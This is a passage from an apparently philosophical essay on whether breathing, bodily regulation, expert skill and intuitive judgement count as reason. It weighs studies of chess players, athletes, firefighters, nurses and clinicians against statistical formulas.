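This might suggest that these patients stay alive by deciding to breathe. *The Cerebral Cost of Breathing* (Sharman, Gallea et al., 2014) compared brain activity in a 29-year-old patient when she breathed unaided and when a ventilator breathed for her, both while she was awake. When she breathed unaided, her brainstem activity was more closely linked to frontal areas involved in attention and control. On the ventilator, her default mode network, a set of regions associated with mind-wandering, was more active. She volunteered that at school she used to put on the ventilator for exams because it made concentrating easier.

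The evidence that the ventilator helped her is thin. In one test she heard 60 digits, three seconds apart, and had to keep adding the last two. She scored 43 in both rounds when breathing on her own, and 45 and 43 on the ventilator. The researchers found a benefit only when they went back and looked at runs of consecutive correct answers, which reached 16 on the ventilator and never exceeded 6 off it. A later review, *fMRI studies evaluating central respiratory control in humans*, nevertheless describes the ventilator as having improved executive functions.

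She reported no feeling of controlling her breath, which matters more for the dispute about reason. Porterfield, who thought that a newborn's mind is fully occupied with its heart and stomach, would probably have welcomed her case, but even she doesn't attend to each breath. Her breathing seems to use some of the brain's systems for deliberate control without being deliberate. If so, we can't tell whether something is a person's own act by checking whether the cortex or the brainstem produces it.

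### Adrenaline on purpose

If people could learn to control their autonomic system directly, the heart and the glands might belong in the same category as breathing. *Voluntary activation of the sympathetic nervous system* (Kox, van Eijk and colleagues, 2014) reports what sounds like such control. The study tested a method developed by Wim Hof, a Dutchman known for withstanding extreme cold. Twelve healthy young men trained for about ten days in meditation, exposure to cold, and breathing exercises in which they breathed fast and deep for several minutes and then held their breath. Another twelve had no training. The researchers then injected all 24 with a small dose of a bacterial toxin that causes a few hours of flu-like illness.

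In the untrained men, blood pressure gradually fell and the blood-pressure loop sped up the heart to compensate. The trained men did their breathing exercises from half an hour before the injection until two and a half hours after it. Their blood already contained more epinephrine (adrenaline) at the start, 1.02 nanomoles per litre compared with 0.35 in the untrained men. Just before the injection it reached 2.08, higher than the levels found in an earlier study of bungee jumpers. Three substances that promote inflammation were 51 to 57 per cent lower than in the untrained men, and one that restrains it was 194 per cent higher. At their worst, the trained men's symptoms were 56 per cent milder.

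These are large effects, but expectation may account for some of them. The untrained men had no placebo training, and the trained men knew what was meant to happen. *The role of outcome expectancies for a training program* (van Middendorp, Kox and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the twelve trained men and found that those who expected more from the training reported fewer symptoms (a rank correlation of −0.71), and that the more optimistic men had more epinephrine (0.76). With only twelve people, these correlations could easily change in a larger study. *Breathwork for Chronic Stress and Mental Health*, a 2025 review, lists small samples, mostly male participants and a high risk of bias among the weaknesses of research on the method.

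Even if the results are accurate, they show voluntary control only in an indirect sense. Kox and colleagues think that the breathing exercises caused most of the effect. Fast breathing made the blood more alkaline, and briefly holding the breath cut its oxygen saturation to around 50 per cent. Both changes are known to raise epinephrine. So the men breathed in a way that made their glands release epinephrine, rather than releasing it directly, as one raises an arm. Cullen similarly thought that Colonel Townshend had slowed his heart by thinking of something frightening.

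This also explains how Anscombe's question can apply to a person's pulse. If a woman runs upstairs to get fit, she can answer when you ask why she is raising her pulse. The question applies to her pulse because it applies to her running, which is how she raises it. If she learns that her heart condition makes this dangerous, she will stop running, and her heart will slow down because she has stopped.

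### Is regulation a kind of inference?

A more ambitious way to bring the body inside reason is to argue that the brain regulates it by inference. The idea goes back to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the 1860s explained perception by "unconscious inferences". If you close your eyes and press gently on the outer corner of one eye, you seem to see a patch of light near the bridge of your nose. Light from that side normally falls on the part of the retina you are pressing. Helmholtz thought the mind in effect concludes that there is a light there, as if reasoning from past experience.

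More recently, Karl Friston, Anil Seth and others have extended this idea to the inside of the body. In their theories, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and works to reduce the difference between prediction and signal. Suppose it expects a blood pressure of 100 and the signals indicate 90. If the signals are three times as reliable as the expectation, they get three quarters of the weight, and the best estimate is 100 + ¾ × (90 − 100) = 92.5. This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. In regulation, however, the brain keeps its expectation and acts on the body, narrowing the arteries until the signals indicate 100.

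These theories describe systems that predict, so they can explain why the body often adjusts in advance, as when the pulse rises before the muscles run short of oxygen. Simple feedback can only react to an error that has already occurred.

Even if the brain performs such calculations when it regulates blood pressure, which is still an open empirical question, an aircraft's navigation system also estimates its position by combining a prediction with unreliable readings, in nearly the way described above, and few people would say that it reasons in the sense at issue here. The treatment of evidence in these theories is also odd. Someone who expected a room to be tidy, found it a mess and cleaned it until her expectation came true would be carrying out a plan, not inferring that the room was tidy. Defenders of these theories accept this and treat action as another way of making predictions come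 true, but then "inference" covers much more than it does when we say that someone inferred rain from a black sky.

Helmholtz himself stressed that we can't correct unconscious inferences by knowing better. We still see the sun go down even though we know that the horizon is turning. The man in the tight collar can't correct his reflex by knowing better either.

The same theories may well be true of the doctor. Her brain could have produced her alarm about the child by weighing what it had learned to expect against what she saw, using the same mathematics it uses to adjust her blood pressure. In that case, the difference between the two must lie in the result rather than the calculation. She can compare her alarm with the mother's remark about the missed nap and stop believing that the child is ill, but her brainstem adjusts her blood pressure whatever she thinks of it.

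## Does an expert who acts without deliberating act from reason?

Before she decides, the doctor has time to weigh her alarm against what the mother tells her. A goalkeeper facing a penalty and a pianist in the middle of a fast passage have no such time, yet they act well. If reason requires time to deliberate, then experts use reason least when they perform best.

### The master who added numbers

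The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accepted this conclusion. With his brother Stuart, he described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. Later she also goes by the sound of the engine, then by her plans for the journey, and in the end she simply changes gear when the situation calls for it. Rand would say that the rules have become automatic. Dreyfus thought that the expert no longer uses them. He compared them to training wheels, which nobody supposes are still there but invisible once a child can ride a bicycle.

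The brothers tried to show this with chess. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play at about five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard about once a second. Kaplan still "more than held his own" against a slightly weaker master. If the sums took up his capacity for conscious calculation, his moves must have come from something else.

That condition is doubtful. The brothers tested only one player, and they didn't report how much better he would have done without the sums. Adding also may not disrupt the kind of thinking that chess needs. In 1996 Trevor Robbins and colleagues had players choose moves while doing a second task. Repeating a word aloud did no harm, but tapping out a pattern on a keypad and making up random sequences of letters did. Strong players suffered about as much as weak ones. People also play worse while counting the corners of a block letter they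 are picturing. So Kaplan could perhaps look a move or two ahead while adding, because looking ahead in chess is more like picturing than like arithmetic.

Dreyfus's second argument is based on how skilled activity feels. In an example that Dreyfus (2007) takes from Heidegger, a carpenter can notice that a hammer is too heavy for the job, but while the work goes well she doesn't notice its weight, or even the hammer itself. In *The return of the myth of the mental*, Dreyfus says that a fully absorbed expert's skill has a content that is "non-conceptual, non-propositional, non-rational and non-linguistic". He allows that people can monitor what they are doing, and that this helps them learn, take coaching and solve problems. But he thinks that experts who monitor a performance while giving it become merely competent. His favourite example was Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player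 who suddenly began to miss the easy throw to first base, though he could still make difficult plays that left him no time to think.

Dreyfus admired experts and ranked their absorbed skill above reason, so he didn't mean "non-rational" as a criticism. He put expert action outside reason because he took reason to be detached and deliberate, as in the narrow view. Someone who rejects that picture of reason can therefore accept everything he says about how experts act and still reject his conclusion.

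### A hiker at a signpost

John McDowell, the philosopher Dreyfus was arguing against, rejected the idea that acting from reason requires deliberating first. In one of his examples, a woman following a marked trail comes to a signpost that points right, and she goes right without stopping to consider whether the signpost gives her a reason to. If asked why she went that way, she can give the signpost as her reason. McDowell thinks she was exercising reason when she turned, even though she didn't reflect first.

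He extends this to fast skills. A person who catches a frisbee understands what she is doing as catching a frisbee, although she neither knows nor thinks about what her fingers do in the last instant. On his account, Knoblauch's trouble began when Knoblauch started to treat the parts of his throw as separate things to do, which is a different activity from throwing. So reflection can ruin a performance that is itself an exercise of reason.

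Dreyfus replied with the example of a grandmaster who plays a brilliant move in a fast game and can't reconstruct why, because he never had a reasoned account of it. He can only say that the position called for it. But that is some sort of answer to the question "Why?", and he wouldn't say anything like it about his pulse. If an enemy bishop had stood one square to the left, the position would have called for a different move, and he would have played differently. His move depends on facts about the board that count in its favour, whether or not he can list them.

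By this stage, Dreyfus and McDowell agree that the expert responds to the situation in fine detail without deliberating. They disagree about whether her response already involves concepts. Bergamin (2016) takes a middle position. He agrees with Dreyfus that the experience involved in absorbed skill is a kind we share with other animals, and that we have to translate it before we can think about it in concepts. But he thinks Dreyfus underrates how much this experience and conceptual thought depend on each other in people, who grow up with a language.

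McDowell once contrasted virtue with the so-called courage of a lioness defending her cubs, which he put down to blind instinct. Yet the lioness also stops fighting when the danger has gone. If responding to the situation is enough for reason, she has some of it, as Peirce thought the palm-swifts did. McDowell thinks reason requires more, and the signpost example suggests that it requires being able to consider one's reason afterwards and doubt it. If the hiker had learned that a joker had turned the post round, she would have gone back.

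### Is skill knowledge of facts?

Another argument that skilled action comes from reason appeals to knowledge. If a skilled cook acts on facts she knows, she acts on considerations, and it is natural to count her actions as exercises of reason.

Ryle opposed this account, mainly with the regress argument, but he did not think skill was mindless. In *The Concept of Mind*, he separated habits from intelligent capacities. Someone acting from mere habit repeats the same performance each time, while someone exercising a skill keeps learning. Ryle's example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind in the dark. The man doesn't recite any rules, but he watches for trouble, tests his footholds and saves his strength. Ryle holds that the mountaineer is thinking what he is doing, and that this thinking is the way he climbs rather than a separate activity.

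In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the idea Ryle had attacked, that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. They argued from grammar that someone who knows where a shop is, or when it shuts, knows a fact that answers the question. They saw no reason to treat "how" differently, so someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They also denied that knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it, since a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play but can't.

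They answered the regress with a point that the philosopher Carl Ginet had already suggested. I show that I know that turning the knob will open the door by turning it as I leave the room, without first calling the fact to mind. If that is right, knowledge of facts can guide an action without any conscious step in between, and the defender of the broad view can use this answer as readily as the follower of Ryle.

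Stanley and Williamson saw a weak point in their own account. I might watch a cyclist and know that her way of riding is a way for me to ride too, and still fall off. They say that I don't yet think of that way of riding in the practical manner that knowing how requires. Critics object that "in the practical manner" brings back the ability that the account was trying to do without. The objection seems fair, but it bears more on what skill is than on whether skill belongs to reason. A cyclist who brakes because the road is wet is responding to the wet road, whether her skill is knowledge of facts or an ability.

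The philosopher Ellen Fridland argues that an expert's skill can't be divided into intelligent knowledge and intentions on one side and a brute mechanism of bodily control on the other. Such a division would be a more serious threat to the broad view, because reason would stop at the decision to play a sonata, and the playing itself would belong to reason no more than digestion does. The blog post *Skilled bodily capacities* (2019) explains that, on her view, people improve their fine motor control partly by building models of the actions they perform, so movement involves flexible cognition, as strategy does. A violinist doesn't choose the pressure of her bow note by note, but it changes with the mood of the phrase, the acoustics of the hall and the sound of the cello beside her, which is more than one would expect of a mechanism that a decision merely triggers.

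### Watching your own swing

All this assumes Dreyfus was right that experts at their best don't think. Montero (2018), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, argues that players consciously think and deliberate even in one-minute games, where each player has one minute for all her moves, an average of little more than a second for each. She draws on two small studies of her own and on players' reports. One strong lightning player thought he could deliberate, very quickly, with half a second left.

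Experts' reports of their own thinking are hard to weigh. The chef Niki Nakayama has said that when she plans a dish her mind is "completely shut off", though planning a dish seems to involve thinking. Some experts may forget their thoughts as soon as they act on them, and others may make their accounts neater afterwards. Two small studies can't settle how often lightning chess players deliberate, but they are evidence against the claim that they never do.

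Psychologists have tested Dreyfus's other claim, that attention spoils skill. In 2001 Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr trained beginners in golf over 270 putts. One group just practised, one practised while listening for a particular word, and one practised in front of a video camera, believing that golf teachers would study the film. The researchers then raised the pressure by offering money that depended on how both the player and a partner performed. The first two groups putted worse than they had just before. The group that had practised on camera, and so was used to thinking about how they looked, putted better.

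The following year Beilock, Carr and two colleagues tested how the focus of attention affects people who are already skilled. Experienced golfers putted while either listening for a tone or watching their own swing and saying "stop" at the end of the follow-through. They putted less accurately when they watched their swing. In a second experiment, footballers dribbled a ball through cones while either listening for words or keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Experienced players using their right foot were slower when they kept track of their touches. Novices did better when they kept track, and so did experienced players using their clumsier left foot.

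So Dreyfus is right that skilled people don't control their movements step by step, and that trying to do so harms their performance. But no footballer in a match cares which side of her foot last touched the ball. She attends to the defender and the gap behind him, and the experiments give no evidence that she would play better if she stopped doing so. Similarly, experienced golfers remember less than novices about the mechanics of the putts they have just made, but more about the higher-level aspects. The cause of Knoblauch's collapse is also uncertain. Similar collapses have ended other baseball careers for reasons no one has established, and in golf some cases of the "yips", a jerk of the hands that ruins a putt, may be a movement disorder.

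Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, offer a theory that accommodates these results. They argue that automatic and deliberate control work together in almost every skilled action. As a person improves, automatic control takes over the details and deliberate control shifts to strategy, doing more as the task gets harder. A mountain biker may let her mind wander on an easy trail, but on a steep, unfamiliar one she chooses her line and decides when to brake, while her balance stays automatic. This explains why a second task often does little harm to experts on a straightforward putt, which needs little thought. The theory also explains how many experts go on improving for years. This is puzzling on Dreyfus's account, because a pianist who never noticed what she was doing would have trouble finding out that her left hand was too loud.

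### First moves and second thoughts

Chess is well suited to measuring how much deliberation contributes, because computers can now rate the quality of a move. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong chess player, began this research in the 1940s by asking players to think aloud. World-class players didn't consider many more moves than weaker experts, but they noticed the promising ones much sooner. After five seconds, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better than a weaker player did after fifteen minutes.

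*Expertise and Intuition* compares Dreyfus's and Herbert Simon's theories of how an expert finds a good move before calculating. For Simon, intuition is recognition. On his account, a chess master has stored many thousands of familiar patterns of pieces, and each brings a suitable move to mind, as a face brings a name. Dreyfus thought that the expert responds to the whole situation and not to a collection of parts.

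Bruce Burns reported in 2004 that chess players' results in blitz games, which allow less than 5 per cent of the normal time, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in their ratings. This suggests that most of the difference between strong and weak players lies in what they can do quickly. But the players who calculate best in an hour may also calculate best in five seconds, so the result doesn't show that blitz players aren't calculating.

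In 2007, Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues found that the faster a chess game was, the less the difference in skill predicted the result, both on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. If strong players relied mainly on quick recognition, having less time would hurt them less than it hurts weak players, and the favourite would win more reliably in fast games. Slow thinking therefore seems to matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

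The two camps have even disagreed about the same results. When Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, and so had much less time for each move, his performance rating was about 2,646 instead of his usual 2,750. Simon and his colleague Fernand Gobet called the drop slight and attributed most of his skill to recognition. Van Harreveld and colleagues pointed out that such a drop would have moved the world's best player down to around sixtieth place. Both descriptions are accurate, because Kasparov with less time still played better than almost everybody alive, but not at the level that made him the best in the world.

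The most direct test compares a player's first idea with her considered choice. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, gave stronger and weaker players chess problems and up to five minutes for each. They used a chess program to evaluate each player's first preferred move and her final choice. The stronger players' first moves were better than the weaker players', but both groups improved on their first moves, so the experts gained from thinking too. The first moves may not have been pure intuition, because players usually look a position over before naming a move and can do some thinking in that time.

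Later research found a less uniform result. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) tested players in three bands of skill, who gave a fast choice, then other candidate moves, then the best move. Some positions turned on long-term strategy and others on short-term tactics, where one mistake loses a piece. The weaker players were more vulnerable in the tactical positions, especially under time pressure. In a repeat of the experiment with players of a slightly lower but still expert standard, skill and the type of position again made a difference, but the lower-rated players' first ideas were not clearly better than their later ones. Good first ideas apparently depend on acquired skill and come more easily in some kinds of position than in others.

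None of this shows how far ahead a player looks. That is very hard to estimate in chess, so in a 2023 study Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers built a computer model that looks ahead along the most promising lines, and fitted it to people's moves. They checked it against how long people took to move and where they looked, then applied it to mobile app data from more than ten million games by over a million people. As people got better at the game, the model had to plan further ahead to reproduce their choices. Experts also remembered positions more accurately.

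This is good evidence that expertise includes looking further ahead, and it counts against the idea that experts no longer plan. It isn't evidence that the planning is conscious. A model can show that a player's moves depend on what would happen four turns later, but the player may have worked through those turns deliberately or may just have found one square more attractive than another.

Strong players also seem to know when thinking will help. In 2022 Evan Russek and colleagues analysed over 12 million online chess games and found that people spent longer on positions where planning did more to improve their choice of move, and that this effect was larger in stronger players. To know when to think longer, a player must first have some sense that a position is different from the others. If she had to deliberate to get that sense, the regress would start again.

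### Letting the habit run

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of self-interest fits this picture of the expert who mostly lets things flow and sometimes intervenes. He introduced it to defend economists, who explain behaviour by self-interest although people hardly ever seem to calculate their interests. Pettit suggested that people mostly act out of habit, but that if a habit starts to harm their interests too much, they notice and reconsider. Self-interest then controls what they do without prompting it.

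On one view, an expert who acts from habit, without deliberating, is still acting rationally, and the habit counts as her own conduct, as long as she has standby control. This means that she lets the habit run but would notice and step in if it went wrong.

A pianist fits the description well, at least at the level of the passage. She lets her fingers play, but if the hall's piano is heavy in the bass, she hears it and lightens her left hand. She can't do this for each note, because a fast passage may need as many as sixteen finger movements a second, too fast for her to hear one note and correct the next. So she has standby control of the passage but not of the individual notes, and it seems right to call the passage her doing and to leave open whether each note is.

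Frankfurt's example of a driver shows how a person can guide something without intervening. A man coasting downhill is happy with his car's speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt thinks he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. This standby control can cover some aspects of an action and not others. Suppose a woman means to stop at the chemist's but drives straight home out of habit, without noticing her mistake. She stops at the red lights and would have braked for a child, so she has standby control over how she responds to traffic but not over her route. This fits our ordinary judgment that she drove sensibly but forgot the chemist's.

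Some experts act too fast to intervene in what they are doing. A shot from close range reaches a goalkeeper in a few tenths of a second, and he can't take back a dive once he has started it. Yet the dive is skilled, and he goes left because the ball went left. Training let him shape the habit, but not this particular dive, so it seems simpler to say that the dive itself responds to a reason and doesn't need supervision to do so.

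Suppose a surgeon is tying a knot, as she has done thousands of times, and for those ten seconds, unknown to her, something in her brain would prevent her from interrupting the habit. The thread holds and the tissue is sound, so she has no need to interrupt it. She seems to have tied this knot as rationally as the one before, since she tied both for the same reason and in the same way. The ability to interrupt a habit is usually good evidence that the habit belongs to someone's reason, but it doesn't seem to be what makes the habit part of their reason.

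The ability to intervene also isn't enough to make an action rational. We can take over our breathing while awake if something goes wrong, but that doesn't make every unnoticed breath rational conduct. McDowell would probably see a deeper mistake in assuming that habits are blind and need rational oversight to count as rational.

Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction*, say the view that habit is automatic, inflexible and unresponsive to reasons is widespread among philosophers, and they think it has helped to keep habits out of the philosophy of action. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in Action*, proposes instead that habitual action is repeated and automatic, in that it involves no deliberation or trying, but that the agent is still responsible for it because it is under her control. He also separates rational actions from actions done for reasons, so a habitual action can be rational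 even if the person doesn't do it for a reason.

Hornett, in *Familiar Paths*, goes further and holds that people act for reasons even when they act out of habit. He goes to Gilmour's Café for coffee at eleven each morning because the coffee is tasty, the staff are friendly and the place is close. Alice goes there for the first time for similar reasons. Hornett thinks he has a reason that she lacks, which is that going there is familiar, and that his habit is a tendency to act for that reason. This works for the café, where familiarity is part of the comfort. It is harder to believe of nail-biting, which Hornett also counts among his habits. A man who is trying to stop will say that he bites his nails although he has no reason to, and familiarity makes it harder for him to stop. If he keeps doing it whatever he thinks, his habit, unlike the café habit, doesn't respond to reasons, and it looks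 like the one Kant described, the lawyer with his string.

### From the goalkeeper to the doctor

Expert action supports the broad view on one point that is hard to dispute. A person can respond to a reason without deliberating, even when there is no time to deliberate. The goalkeeper's dive is enough to refute the claim that responding to a reason always requires deliberation, even though the chess experiments found that experts also deliberate a good deal.

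Showing that the goalkeeper acts for a reason is not enough to show that he is *reasoning*. A defender of the narrow view can say that he acted for a reason without reasoning, as the hiker did at the signpost, and McHugh and Way's definition allows this. The broad view must also show that he dives using the same capacity he uses to argue about tactics at half-time. The way the two activities affect each other gives this some support. He tells himself at half-time that the striker always shoots low, and in the second half he gets down faster. A belief he reached by reasoning has directly changed what he does without reasoning, and the change makes sense given what he believes. Unconscious processes such as digestion do not respond to his conclusions in this way.

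Practice also widens the range of reasons that a person can respond to. Shepherd (2021), who connects skill with sensitivity to reasons, notes that even becoming stronger, faster or more supple can do this. A thin ledge is a reason to go left for a climber who has trained her fingers, but not for a beginner on the same rock. The climber's finger strength is not part of her reason, but it affects which reasons she has.

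An action can be quick and done without deliberation and still respond to reasons, but it doesn't follow that every process that happens this way does. The heartbeat, for example, happens without deliberation but doesn't respond to reasons.

The doctor is much more like the goalkeeper, but they differ in two ways. He sees at once whether he was right, while she may send a child home and never hear of him again, so her practice may have taught her less than his did. The goalkeeper can also explain why he went left by pointing to the ball, whereas the doctor can only point to the child, without saying what about him prompted her judgment.

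## How good are judgements made without deliberation?

The doctor's worry about a feverish child may respond to reasons and still be wrong most of the time. In the Flemish study of gut feelings, doctors thought that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a bad feeling about 46 of these children, including two of the six, so the feeling was right about once in 23 times. Serious illness was still more than twenty times as common among those 46 as in the whole group, where it affected about one child in 560. Six ill children are too few for a precise figure, and the English study, which asked a broader question, did not confirm the result.

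If the doctor sent every such child to hospital, she would nearly always be wrong. But examining the child again, or telling his mother when to come back, takes little effort and might save a life. So an intuition that is usually wrong can still be useful if the person knows roughly how much to trust it.

### Recognition

In Simon's account of the chess master, a cue brings up an answer stored in memory. He meant this to apply to experts of every kind. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein both endorse the account in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition and Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions work. On this account, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

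Simon wrote computer models of this process, built from rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The knee-jerk reflex also seems to follow such a rule, but it happens regardless of the person's goal, whereas Simon's conditions can include that goal. For example, the sight of hot fat in a pan makes a cook reach for the potatoes and a fire inspector look for the lid.

Intuitive recognition is reliable only when a situation contains real cues to recognise. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers took them through particular cases and drew up a list of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, and new nurses now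 learn from it. This is good evidence that the nurses' intuitions rested on real signs of illness.

### A house that went quiet

Klein's best-known evidence comes from firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, where an officer could have acted differently. The officers had made 78 per cent of these decisions in less than a minute. They had compared options in fewer than 12 per cent, and in most of the rest they had recognised a familiar kind of situation and taken the usual action for it. Many of the officers didn't think they had made decisions.

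In one incident, a fire officer led his crew into a burning house, found what seemed to be the heart of the fire at the back, and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than he expected. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting extremely hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense.

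Klein and colleagues explain it without one:

1. The officer took the fire for an ordinary house fire, a kind he knew well.
2. That led him to expect certain things. Water should beat the flames back, and a fire hot enough to feel so fierce should also be noisy.
3. Neither expectation came true.
4. The mismatch was itself a cue. It did not tell him what was wrong, only that he was not in the situation he had thought he was in.

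The fire commander was aware of the heat, the quiet and the water's failure to control the fire, but he did not consciously reason from these to the conclusion that his crew was in danger. His order to leave still responded to a reason, since he would presumably have stayed if the water had worked.

More often the situation does match a pattern, and a course of action comes to mind with it. In Klein's model, the officer then imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work. If so, he does it. If it would almost work, he adapts it, and if he can't, he turns to the next idea. He takes the first workable option without looking for the best one, a strategy Simon called satisficing.

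Another officer used this strategy to decide, in less than a minute, how to rescue a woman who had jumped off a highway overpass and was lying, barely conscious, face down across the supports of a road sign. Two of his crew were holding her arms and legs. The standard rescue harness fastens at the front, so he pictured turning her over, which would endanger all three of them. He then pictured fastening it from behind, which would strain her back. He rejected another standard strap for the same reasons. Then he remembered that the belts firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders buckle easily from behind, and he called for one.

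The belt was made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a second crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have been simpler. Imagining an option can expose its faults, but it doesn't always do so, and it can't help with an option that never comes to mind.

Klein (2008) calls his model a blend of intuition and analysis. Pattern matching is intuitive, while the imagining is conscious and deliberate. He thinks that matching alone would be too risky because it sometimes produces a flawed option, and that full deliberation would let the fire get out of control. The rescue on the overpass gives the broad view only partial support, because a defender of the narrow view can say that the imagining was the officer's reasoning. The order to leave the house is better evidence for the broad view,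 because no imagining came before it.

These are also stories that people told from memory about incidents the researchers had picked for being unusual. If an officer's sixth sense had led him to leave a sound building, the story would have been much less memorable. The study examined how officers decided, not whether they decided correctly. Collins, in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, accepts that stories can convey the subtleties of expertise but doubts that they can reliably identify causes.

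### What experience can teach

Kahneman and Klein set out to examine their disagreement about intuition and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with stable cues and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They attribute any intuition that proves right without these conditions to luck.

The neonatal nurse is in a better position to learn good intuitive judgement than an expert who forecasts political events many years ahead. Babies who are about to become seriously ill probably show early signs that are much the same from one baby to the next. The nurse sees a great many babies and finds out within a day or so which of them were infected. The political expert has no such regularity to learn from, because history depends on too many accidents. He also makes few similar forecasts, and he learns the outcome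 years later, when he can easily explain a failure away. Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts for some fifteen years and found that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. In later tournaments, where forecasters answered questions about the next few months and got regular scores, Tetlock did find people who were consistently good. They tended to work hard, revising their estimates often and in small steps.

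Feedback can also reinforce bad intuitions. In the early twentieth century, one physician was admired for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself and made his predictions come true.

A person's confidence in an intuition doesn't show whether it is reliable. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein think confidence often reflects how coherent a person's information is, and weak evidence can be very coherent. They therefore advise evaluating an intuition by looking at the environment and the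 person's history of learning from it.

The quality of judgements made without deliberation can vary within one person's job. A financial analyst may be good at judging how well a company's products will sell but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced, since the market price already reflects what everybody knows. Similarly, a doctor who sees far more ear infections than cases of meningitis probably has better intuitions about ear infections.

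The analyst's hunch about the shares is still the same kind of thing as the nurse's hunch about the baby. He too is moved by considerations he thinks are relevant, such as the chief executive's confidence, but they aren't. We say that someone who deliberates from worthless evidence reasons badly. Defenders of the broad view can say the same of the analyst, and they must if they accept that reason can fail as well as succeed.

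### Experts against arithmetic

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The experts, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as success at college and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had but were more accurate in almost every comparison.

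In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with formulas. The formulas were better in 63 and the experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. Formulas had a large advantage in tasks such as diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts. A 2013 analysis by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas also did better in hiring. When employers combined test scores and interview ratings by formula, the result correlated at about 0.44 with later job performance, compared with about 0.28 when they combined the same kinds of information in their heads.

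In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that weighted the test's eleven scales to best reproduce that clinician's judgements, then compared the two on new patients. The formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It was built without the patients' true diagnoses, so it can hardly have contained more knowledge than the clinician had. It was more accurate because it always gave the same answer for the same scores, while a clinician may judge the same profile differently on different days.

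The clinicians who did worse than the formulas were free to think their cases over, and many surely did. The results therefore count against informal judgement, quick and slow alike, and do not show that deliberation is more reliable than intuition. They also come mainly from fields where the cues are weak. According to Kahneman and Klein, no study in this tradition has found experts missing a strong cue that the formula used.

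Meehl himself pointed out that a formula can miss relevant facts. Suppose a formula based on a man's habits predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight. If he broke his leg this morning, his neighbour will change her prediction, but the formula's prediction will stay the same unless somebody included broken legs in it. Unlike the formula, she is responding to a reason, even if the formula is right more often than she is over a year. Meehl also thought that experts believe they have found such exceptions far too often, and overrule the formula when they should leave it alone.

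### Leaving things out

Gigerenzer argues that when we don't know all the options and their probabilities, a simple rule that ignores information can predict better than a method that uses it all. People tend to treat simple rules as rough substitutes for the proper calculation they would do if they had time. He thinks this is true only when all the options and probabilities are known, as at a roulette table.

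One of the rules he has studied is called "take the best". Suppose you have to say which of two German cities is larger:

1. Take the cue that has been most reliable, perhaps whether a city is the national capital. If only one of them has it, choose that one and stop.
2. If not, go to the next most reliable cue, such as having a football team in the top league.
3. Carry on until a cue separates the two cities. If none does, guess.

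In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the rule "take the best" with multiple regression, a standard technique that weighs all the cues together, on twenty problems. On the data used to set up both methods, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take the best 75 per cent. On new cases, regression fell to 68 per cent and take the best to 71. A method with many weights to adjust fits both the pattern in past cases and chance features that do not recur in new ones.

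In 2009 Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared fourteen elaborate ways of choosing an investment portfolio with the rule of dividing the money equally, and found that none was consistently better. They estimated that for 25 assets, the textbook method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to do better than equal division.

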